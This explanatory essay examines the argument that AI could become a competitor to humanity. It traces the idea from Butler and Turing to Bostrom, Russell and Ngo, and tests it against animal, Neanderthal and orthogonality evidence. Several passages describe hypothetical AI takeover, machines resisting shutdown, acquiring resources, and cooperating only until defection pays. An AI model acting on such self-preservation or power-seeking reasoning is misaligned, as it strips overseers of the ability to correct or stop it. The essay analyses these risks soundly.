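# AI as a competitor to humanity: the arguments and the catastrophic risks

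## What does it mean to call AI a competitor to humanity?

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could become a competitor to humanity rests on a comparison between people and other animals. Humans largely decide which species keep their habitat and survive. For example, the survival of wild gorillas over the next century depends on what people do with forests, guns and farmland, and hardly at all on what gorillas do. Many researchers attribute this power to human intelligence. If they are right, building machines more intelligent than people may put humanity in the gorillas' position, with its survival depending on what the machines do.

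Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped lay the foundations of modern AI, told the Wall Street Journal that building much smarter machines with their own preservation goals would be "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the remark in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. Bengio has since become more hopeful about a remedy, saying in January 2026 that new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026).

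Humanity has had rivals of comparable intelligence before. *Homo sapiens* shared the Earth with other human species, including Neanderthals, until the last of them died out tens of thousands of years ago. AI would be the first such rival since then, and the first that people had built.

### Terms, and the state of the technology

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. One example is a program that receives a fault report, searches the code, writes a repair, tests it and tries again if the test fails. A program that translates a sentence on request is not an agent.

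An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A system might meet the first standard but not the second, by serving its developer faithfully and everyone else badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines misalignment so that the relevant intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

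Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every human is still far from superintelligent, because it excels at only one task. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that at least matches people across cognitive tasks.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape a good future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a shorter definition from another philosopher, Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and under either definition everyone could survive the catastrophe.

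What AI systems can do in late 2026 depends a good deal on whether a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete, measured by how long human testers need. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially on a new set with much longer tasks. Models are better at coding and mathematics than at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by METR researchers, finds that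 the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### History of the idea

The idea that machines could compete with humanity is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that descends from the lever. He argues that people shape machines by keeping and improving the useful ones, much as natural selection shapes animals. He concludes that people are making their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines a self-regulating power that will do for them what intellect did for humans.

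Butler expects machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to exterminate them. He thinks people will probably be better off, because machines need humans to feed, repair and build them. But machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce without help, and he argues that people have every interest in giving them that ability. Butler ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

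Butler's letter is satire, with jokes about courtship between steam engines, and it relies on analogy where an argument would need evidence. But it separates the question of whether machines will come to rule from whether people will fare badly under them, which later writers sometimes conflate. Butler reworked the letter as the "Book of the Machines" in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

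Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, took Butler's satire seriously. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) gave reasons that did not apply to Butler's steam engines: thinking machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He thought they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", in the way *Erewhon* describes.

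The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was more hopeful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depends on the early building of a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints. But he added that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the line often leave out.

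*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opens with a fable about Good's condition. A flock of sparrows decides that an owl would be a great help with building nests and watching for the cat, and sets out to find an owl's egg or an abandoned chick. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that they can learn taming afterwards. Two or three stay behind to work on the problem, with no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. Its point is that a method of control has to exist before the thing it controls, but the sparrows put most of their effort into finding the egg.

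Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the comparison with animals its best-known name, the gorilla problem. The gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and the gorilla's future now depends on what humans allow. A Cato Institute review of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes him describing the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell rejects the usual reply that people could switch the machines off. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen this and taken steps to prevent it, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off. He also notes that Turing took little comfort from the idea, remarking that even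 if people could keep the machines down by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

Toby Ord drew the same contrast between humans and other species a year later, in the *Nautilus* extract *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord writes that humanity can choose its future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. But he concedes that losing the position of most intelligent beings on Earth might not matter much in itself, because people might have ways to keep control anyway, a possibility the animal comparison tends to obscure. Ord is worried because the few researchers working on those ways find the task much harder than they expected.

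The label "second species" comes from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, although *The Economist* had already used the phrase "a second intelligent species" in its review of Bostrom's book. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo warns that humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. He finds this plausible but vague, and sets out to break it into claims that people can examine one at a time.

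### The second species argument

The steps below follow the compact version of the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence and arguments about the future of AI. The right-hand column lists the questions each step depends on.

| | Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better. | Did intelligence give humans power over other species? |
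| Premise 2 | Any new "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would therefore dominate humans in the same way. | Would AI systems have goals that conflict with ours? Could AI systems take control by force or deception? Could people lose control by coming to depend on AI? |
| Premise 3 | AI will in effect be such a "species". | Would market and military competition favour AI that displaces people? How fast could AI move from matching people to far exceeding them? |
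| Conclusion | AI will dominate humans. | Could people and more capable AI live together? How likely is catastrophe? |

Who could govern the technology is a question for every row, because the argument describes what happens if nobody intervenes.

The second premise generalizes from one past case and leaves out what the new species wants. Humans spread across the planet because they had uses for it, and a machine with superior abilities but no such drive might not dominate anything. Ngo's version adds the missing assumption about goals. Ngo argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned with human ones, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

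In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo also ranks these claims by his confidence in each, assuming the ones before it are true. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, and next that misaligned superintelligent agents would gain control. The claim about misalignment comes third. He is least sure that the systems would be agents pursuing long-term, large-scale goals, and he concedes that his reasoning about goals may rely too heavily on the human case. AI companies have since built many agents, which answers part of that doubt, but an agent that works for a day on an assigned task is still very different from one that pursues its own large-scale goals.

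The conclusion also has a weaker version, that AI dominates humans, and a stronger one. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) gives the stronger version, in which humans lose control of the future and the future loses most of its value. The loss of value needs a separate argument, because a dominant party may treat the weaker one well, as Butler's machines did.

Some defenders of the argument make only modest claims for it. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith calling it "very far from airtight logic" but recommending it to anyone who has two sentences to explain the risk. Ngo defends it with Russell's analogy of a message from space announcing that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, but they would still have good reason to prepare. Used this way, the argument justifies examining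 each premise closely but doesn't show that the premises are true.

### Three senses of "competitor"

The literature on AI describes several ways it could compete with humanity. AI could try to defeat people, as a chess opponent does, take resources they need, as a weed does, or do their work for less money, as a cheaper supplier does. Each claim requires different evidence.

Bengio's machines with preservation goals are opponents, agents that seek something people also want or seek to get people out of the way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the example of computer games, in which AI players already have goals directly opposed to those of the human players and increasingly win. The argument depends on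 which goals AI systems have, and AI Impacts records the objection that they may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans.

AI could displace people without any system aiming to do so, much as a weed displaces other plants because the conditions suit it. Butler had something like this in mind when he wrote that usefulness does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In modern terms, competition favours whatever behaviour survives well, even if none of the competitors would have chosen it. If companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI outgrow those that hold back, AI spreads at people's expense. It is uncertain whether AI would intensify such contests, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and AI might also help rivals reach agreements.

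AI could compete with people for work as a cheaper supplier would. AI systems might become so much better than people at work and at making decisions that people hand most of both over to them. AI Impacts compares humanity in this position to Henry VI of England, crowned as a child, who held the office of king but could hardly act in his own interests because his advisers were so much more competent. A reasonable objection is that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks without losing power as a result, and they could make AI systems compete for their business much as companies do now.

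One system could be all three kinds of competitor, but the argument for each can fail separately. If AI systems never develop goals of their own, they can't be opponents, but they could still crowd people out as a weed does or undercut them as a cheaper supplier does. Alignment wouldn't prevent every kind of competition either. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, employers could stop needing workers, and governments could stop needing soldiers and clerks. Most people could then have less influence than before, even though every owner was satisfied.

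### The outcomes people fear

These fears all involve loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, whether the systems took control or people gave it to them. One route is an AI takeover, in which AI systems use violence or deception to seize power against human wishes. Another is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence in small steps as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Bengio and colleagues also recognise this second route, which they call "passive loss of control".

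Either route could have several outcomes. The worst is extinction. AI systems might kill people deliberately because people are an obstacle, or incidentally by using the land and energy people need for something else. Some people might instead survive in whatever space AI systems leave them, much as wild chimpanzees survive in the space humans leave them. Or people might live comfortably without making any of the decisions.

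Ord illustrates that last outcome with two works of fiction. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, conditioning and drugs keep people content with shallow lives. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, robots built to protect people forbid them to do anything risky. Ord counts both among the better results of a flawed attempt at alignment, because both assume that the builders were at least trying to serve human values.

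Whether comfort without power is a catastrophe depends on what people value. Carlsmith treats the step from humanity's disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise, which a reader can reject. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might prefer the future Butler described, in which machines keep humans comfortably, as people keep horses, to the present world, but someone who thinks humanity should choose its own course would count that future as a permanent loss.

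People deliberately using AI to cause harm is a different danger. Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use, and they classify loss of control as a malfunction. A terrorist group that designs a pathogen with a model's help might kill millions, and so might a government with AI-designed weapons, but in each case a person chose the target. Aligning the system with its user does not prevent this harm, because an obedient system is a more effective weapon. Ngo separates misuse for the same reason and warns that it would remain a danger even if the second species argument failed.

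It is hard to classify a case in which a small group uses obedient AI to take power over everyone else. Most of humanity could permanently lose any say in what happens, much as in an AI takeover, but someone could still order the AI to act differently.

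## Did intelligence give humans power over other species?

The first premise of the second species argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because humans think and coordinate better. Population figures are good evidence of human dominance. It is harder to settle whether better thinking and coordination are the main cause, because researchers have very few cases to compare when no other living species has comparable power.

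### How far human dominance extends

One measure of a species' success is its biomass, the total weight of its living members. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) used hundreds of earlier studies to estimate the biomass of every major group of organisms, measured as the carbon in their bodies. The estimates were about 0.1 gigatonnes of carbon for livestock, 0.06 for humans and 0.007 for wild mammals, so wild mammals make up about 4% of the mammal total.

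A revision five years later gave a similar result. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) used live weight instead of carbon and estimated 630 million tonnes of livestock, 390 million tonnes of people, 40 million tonnes of wild sea mammals and 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) converts these numbers into shares of 36% for humans, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild mammals. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

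The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain. Critics who extrapolated from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, called such results unreasonably high and pointed out that about 85% of the weight came from ten species. Even if the critics' number replaced the original 20 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up only about 9% of the total.

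Around half of the large land mammal species died out between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. They estimate that the biomass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since before those extinctions, though they warn that the earlier biomass is very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring that warning.

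Biomass is a poor measure of power, however. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans do, but they are not powerful. Termites weigh about as much as humanity, and arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) and fish make up most animal biomass. AI Impacts offers a more useful test of dominance: whether people get their way when they and other animals want the same land. They tend to, but rats and mosquitoes are exceptions, since both thrive in cities despite centuries of efforts to get rid of them.

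People were also responsible for the very different fortunes of the two subspecies of eastern gorilla. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorilla, which lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, has declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000 animals. The mountain gorilla recovered from fewer than 620 animals in the 1980s to 1,063 at the last published count. In September 2026, a Ugandan official said early data from a new census showed further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

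Mountain gorillas owe this recovery to constant human attention. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* describes their habitat as two patches of forest, together smaller than 800 square kilometres and both surrounded by dense human settlement. Conservation staff follow the animals, remove snares and treat their respiratory diseases. One census counted 604 gorillas in the Virunga Mountains, 418 of them in groups used to people, according to The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*. Nearby villagers receive a share of what tourists pay to see the gorillas. The main dangers also come from people, including infections that visitors carry and fighting in eastern Congo. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

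### Individual intelligence or culture?

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains. The simplest explanation of human power is that a bigger brain is better at everything, so humans remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) calls this the general intelligence hypothesis and tests it against the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that young children have a special talent for communicating with other people and learning from them, and that they use it to learn most of their other distinctively human skills from their culture.

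The two hypotheses make different predictions about children too young for school. If humans have more general intelligence, toddlers should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the human advantage is cultural, toddlers should do about as well as apes on tasks involving objects and much better on social tasks.

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. In a typical physical task, the experimenter hid a reward, moved the containers around and let the participant choose one. In a typical social task, the participant had to use the experimenter's gestures to find the reward. The table gives the share of trials that each group got right, overall and on two of the tasks.

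| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks overall and did about twice as well on social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. The chimpanzees were much better at using a stick.

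The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected to the social tests in a letter to *Science*, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008). They pointed out that the children had a parent beside them and took cues from a member of their own species, while the apes sat alone and took cues from a human. This would matter far more for reading another's behaviour than for finding a grape under a cup. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and that the only study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. The reply weakens the objection, but a single comparison is not much evidence either way.

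A more important limitation for the premise is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were not yet three. The experiment shows what humans start with, and human adults could still be far better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects. Herrmann and colleagues also concede that the children did better on several tasks about cause and effect, such as working out from a noise which container held the reward. The distinctive human ability might therefore be to infer hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. David Premack, a psychologist who studied the minds of apes, proposed another difference. He told Scientific American, in *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, that each of an animal's abilities is extremely narrow and tied to one goal.

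The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia in 1860 and 1861. Stranded on the way back, the explorers starved in country where Aboriginal people lived well. They had learned from local people to eat nardoo, a fern, but they probably skipped the preparation steps that make it safe, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their intelligence did not help them, because the right method is hard for anyone to work out alone. Henrich argues that such knowledge builds up as people copy those who are successful, add small improvements and pass the result on, often without knowing why it works. He also argues that large, well-connected populations build up more of it, because more people can invent things and remember them. Archaeologists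 dispute some of his evidence for this last claim, especially the apparent loss of complex tools in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from the mainland.

The history of human dominance fits Henrich's account well. People 50,000 years ago had brains like those of people today, but most of the growth in human and livestock biomass came after farming began. Our World in Data attributes this growth to fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer, more productive crops and cleared land. The Europeans who conquered much of the Americas were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, but they had ships, steel and horses, and they carried diseases to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity.

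Intelligence still matters, because human culture requires minds that can absorb it. De Waal and colleagues emphasize that wild chimpanzees learn local traditions from one another, but chimpanzees have not built anything like a steel industry from them. The premise therefore holds if "thinking and coordinating better" includes learning from others, but not if it means that a human alone is powerful. Carlsmith grants in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a person without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

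A machine that outthinks any one person would therefore be in the position of Burke and Wills if it had to manage alone. To dominate humans as humans dominate other species, it would have to compete with billions of people and everything they have inherited. AI Impacts lists this as an objection to the whole argument.

Carlsmith answers that AI systems could have these advantages too, since they could form groups, use existing technology and invent more. Copying an AI system is far easier than educating a child, and information can pass between systems more easily than between brains. Human companies already achieve more than individuals, but human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Neither would be true of a company made up entirely of AIs. AI systems also don't have to start from nothing as early humans did, because developers train them on much of what people have written.

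The answer is a good one about capability, but it leaves two gaps. First, copies that share knowledge might still want different things, and a group that cannot cooperate gains little from its size. Second, people would have access to much of what AI systems discovered, whereas gorillas have never been able to use human science. Carlsmith himself acknowledges that the role of culture, technology and economic exchange in human dominance is a key reason the warning about building more intelligent agents might mislead.

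### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer precedent than gorillas because, like humans, they had culture. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans, and they made stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. That is plausible for chimpanzees, but there is little evidence that humans prevailed over Neanderthals by planning better.

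*The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (Tom Higham and colleagues, 2014) dated material from about 40 sites between Spain and Russia. It concluded that Neanderthals had disappeared from Europe by about 40,000 years ago, after sharing the continent with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years. At 25 years to a generation, the overlap lasted at least a hundred generations, so no one could have witnessed the whole replacement.

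Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. *Neandertal ancestry through time* (Iasi et al., 2024) compared more than 300 ancient and modern genomes and found that most of the interbreeding took place over some 7,000 years, beginning about 50,000 years ago. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still carry 1 to 2% Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans therefore partly absorbed the Neanderthals, which has no obvious parallel with AI.

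Researchers have proposed competition, climate and interbreeding as causes of the Neanderthals' extinction, and in 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann tried to separate their effects in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*. In his computer model, populations of Neanderthals and modern humans grow, migrate, interbreed and compete for food across a map on which temperature and vegetation change as they did in the last ice age. Timmermann varied the strength of each factor and checked whether the Neanderthals died out at about the right time and place. Abrupt climate swings and interbreeding had only minor effects. He got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

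The result supports competition as an explanation but does not show that intelligence decided the outcome. The advantage is an assumption about food built into the model. Timmermann suggested that it might represent better hunting, but also resistance to disease or higher fertility, which have little to do with intelligence.

Other models explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without assuming that modern humans had any advantage. In 2017, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that chance could account for the replacement if modern humans kept arriving from Africa and Neanderthals had no comparable source of newcomers. Two years later, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations with no competitors and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates, and random swings in births and deaths could together have wiped them out within 10,000 years. These models don't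 establish that such causes were the actual ones, only that they could have been enough. The extinction also came so soon after modern humans spread through Europe that the timing is hard to attribute to coincidence.

If Timmermann is right, a rival that was somewhat better at getting food replaced the Neanderthals over thousands of years. Their disappearance is then a warning about competition that requires no plan, as when a weed displaces other plants. If Kolodny and Feldman are right, the Neanderthals offer no support for the premise, because the humans who replaced them had no relevant superiority.

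### Does intelligence usually bring dominance?

Among non-human animals, more intelligent species do not generally dominate less intelligent ones. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees and mice. Ravens do not dominate other species either, although *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that they performed about as well as great apes in tests modelled on those of Herrmann and colleagues.

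A defender of the premise can reply that intelligence brings little power until a species can accumulate knowledge across generations, which only humans can do. This explains the elephants, but it weakens the argument about AI. If humans dominate gorillas because only humans have cumulative culture, then a machine with more of what humans already have might not have the same advantage over humans. Examples from the animal kingdom can't show whether it would gain only a moderate advantage or cross another threshold, with results as hard for people to imagine as a steel industry is for a chimpanzee.

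Another objection is that "cognitive ability" covers many different things. AI Impacts notes that a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but has no power over people. Carlsmith avoids the problem by considering only tasks that give significant power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military or political strategy. The claim can then be tested by checking which of these tasks AI systems do better than experts. The premise also depends less on comparisons with animals, because the evidence that skill at strategy or engineering brings power comes mostly from human history.

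In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, the AI researcher Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors use biology to dispute the analogy, denying that superior intelligence determines which species go extinct. Their counterexample is the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. Plants are thought to have helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. It killed off three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and his co-authors know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction.

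The plants show that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but this is consistent with the premise that intelligence gives power to a species that has it. The example is also rather uncomfortable for anyone seeking reassurance, since the plants destroyed most other species without deliberately competing with them or being aware of them.

Richards and colleagues make a stronger argument about how one species wipes out another. They write that it does so by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. In their view, a superintelligent system would have reason to preserve people because they supply its energy, chips and buildings, so mutual dependence is more likely than conflict. Butler expected this dependence to end once machines could reproduce without help. Richards and colleagues similarly accept that if machines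 ran everything from the mines to the data centres, a superintelligence might decide that humans were unnecessary. But they think such an economy is a long way off and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. They therefore disagree with Butler about how long the dependence will last and whether people will use that time to act.

### Control by the less intelligent

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there are few natural examples of "a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent systems". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports that he compared human supervision of AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

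Infants are the best-known counterexample, and Hinton has used them as the basis of a proposal for AI that protects people. But a baby's control over its parents is narrow. It can get them out of bed several times a night by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or what the family spends. The baby doesn't need intelligence to have this influence, because evolution gave parents a strong urge to look after their children.

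Some parasites control their hosts without any intelligence. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism that reproduces in cats, makes infected rodents less afraid of cats. It acts directly on the host's body, and it evolved this ability through an immense number of trials. AI developers also have direct access to the system they want to control, since they can inspect and alter its internal workings, but they may have far fewer chances to get it right.

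People also control others who are better than them at particular things. Ministers direct scientists, and patients can dismiss their surgeons. Courts, wages and professional rivals restrain the experts, who are also human and have about the same general abilities as the people they serve. Each of these arrangements would be harder to maintain if the gap in ability were much larger.

Hinton's remark is accurate, but a shortage of examples proves less than it seems to. In each of these cases, something gave the more intelligent party a motive to comply or removed its ability to refuse, so a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one when such a mechanism exists. Nature also has no examples of a less intelligent party designing the more intelligent one.

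### What the analogy can support

The most important difference between humanity's position and the gorilla's is that humans are the ones creating AI. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces AI. He adds that whether their control will be good enough is a further question. The gorilla analogy can't be used to answer that question, because no animal has ever helped design its successor.

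The comparison with animals does support the more limited conclusion that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that is not hostile to it. Nobody set out to destroy Grauer's gorillas, but mining and farming threaten their forests. People gained their power partly by learning from one another and building on what earlier generations knew, and neither ability seems to require a human body.

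The analogy is a much worse guide to how the weaker party will fare. Under human dominance, many of the largest land mammals died out, Grauer's gorillas declined, mountain gorillas recovered, and cattle became far more numerous than their wild ancestors ever were. Differences in the animals' intelligence explain very little of this variation, which depended much more on what people wanted from each animal and what they were willing to give up for it.

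## Would AI systems have goals that conflict with ours?

If the fate of a weaker species depends mostly on what the dominant one wants, humanity's fate alongside more capable machines would depend on what those machines were trying to achieve. Here, a machine has a goal if it steers events towards some outcome and changes its methods when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

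### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, contradicts the common assumption that a very intelligent machine would recognise a pointless or cruel goal and give it up. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled in this sense and use its skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

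The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and skill at planning is what would make a machine powerful.

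In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence but deny that it supports a warning about superintelligence. An adult who plays chess with a child may decide to lose so that the child enjoys the game. A chess program can't do this because it can't take anything beyond the board into account, and for the same reason it isn't dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things beyond the board, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine that could consider this wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth the harm.

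The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could question its goal, but its only standard for answering would be that same goal. Suppose a machine that exists to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and making paperclips will nearly always win. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal. The paperclip machine would also fully understand that killing people makes them suffer, but it wouldn't treat that as a reason not to kill them.

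Häggström assumes a machine with one clear and fixed goal, and his reply works for such a machine. He doubts that people have final goals of this kind, and people do sometimes change their values after thinking about them. A machine that resembled people in this way might do the same. But reflection might not protect humanity. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate that position, and a reflective machine might find those arguments convincing.

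A more practical objection is that the thesis establishes only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this modest claim, then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means logical possibility, but he also writes that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. It is much less obvious for systems that learn from human writing.

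### How a harmless goal could lead to conflict

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that a machine with a strange goal would get in people's way, even if the goal itself did not conflict with theirs. His favourite example is a robot that wants only to play good chess. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), his account of a 2008 talk, he warns that unless people design the robot very carefully, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources. It would do so because it can't play chess while it is off and more computing power would improve its play. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he adds that it would also want money for chess books and tutors.

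Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have the same intermediate aims. He lists five: staying in operation, keeping their present goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Such agents could come into conflict with people, who want the same resources and want to be able to switch the agents off.

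Even a goal with a natural end can have this effect, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips to a certain specification. It makes and measures them, then calculates a chance of, say, one in a thousand that one is faulty. A second round of measurement might reduce that chance to one in ten thousand, and a third to one in a hundred thousand. If someone turns the machine off after the first round, the risk of failure stays ten times higher than it would have been after a second. The machine therefore has a reason to stay on, and to obtain better instruments, more electricity to run them and spare wire in case a paperclip needs replacing. The benefit shrinks with every round but never reaches zero, and the machine has no other goal to pursue instead.

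As Bostrom notes, the machine in the example keeps checking only if doing so has no relevant downside for it. If its goal included even a small penalty for using electricity, it would soon stop. A machine also needs the ability to act on its reasons. Bostrom expects an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or that has equally powerful rivals, to find that taking more resources is often not worth the effort. He therefore concludes that a machine may cooperate with people while cooperation serves its goal and stop once it has a better option, so good behaviour from a weak machine is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

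### What Turner and colleagues proved

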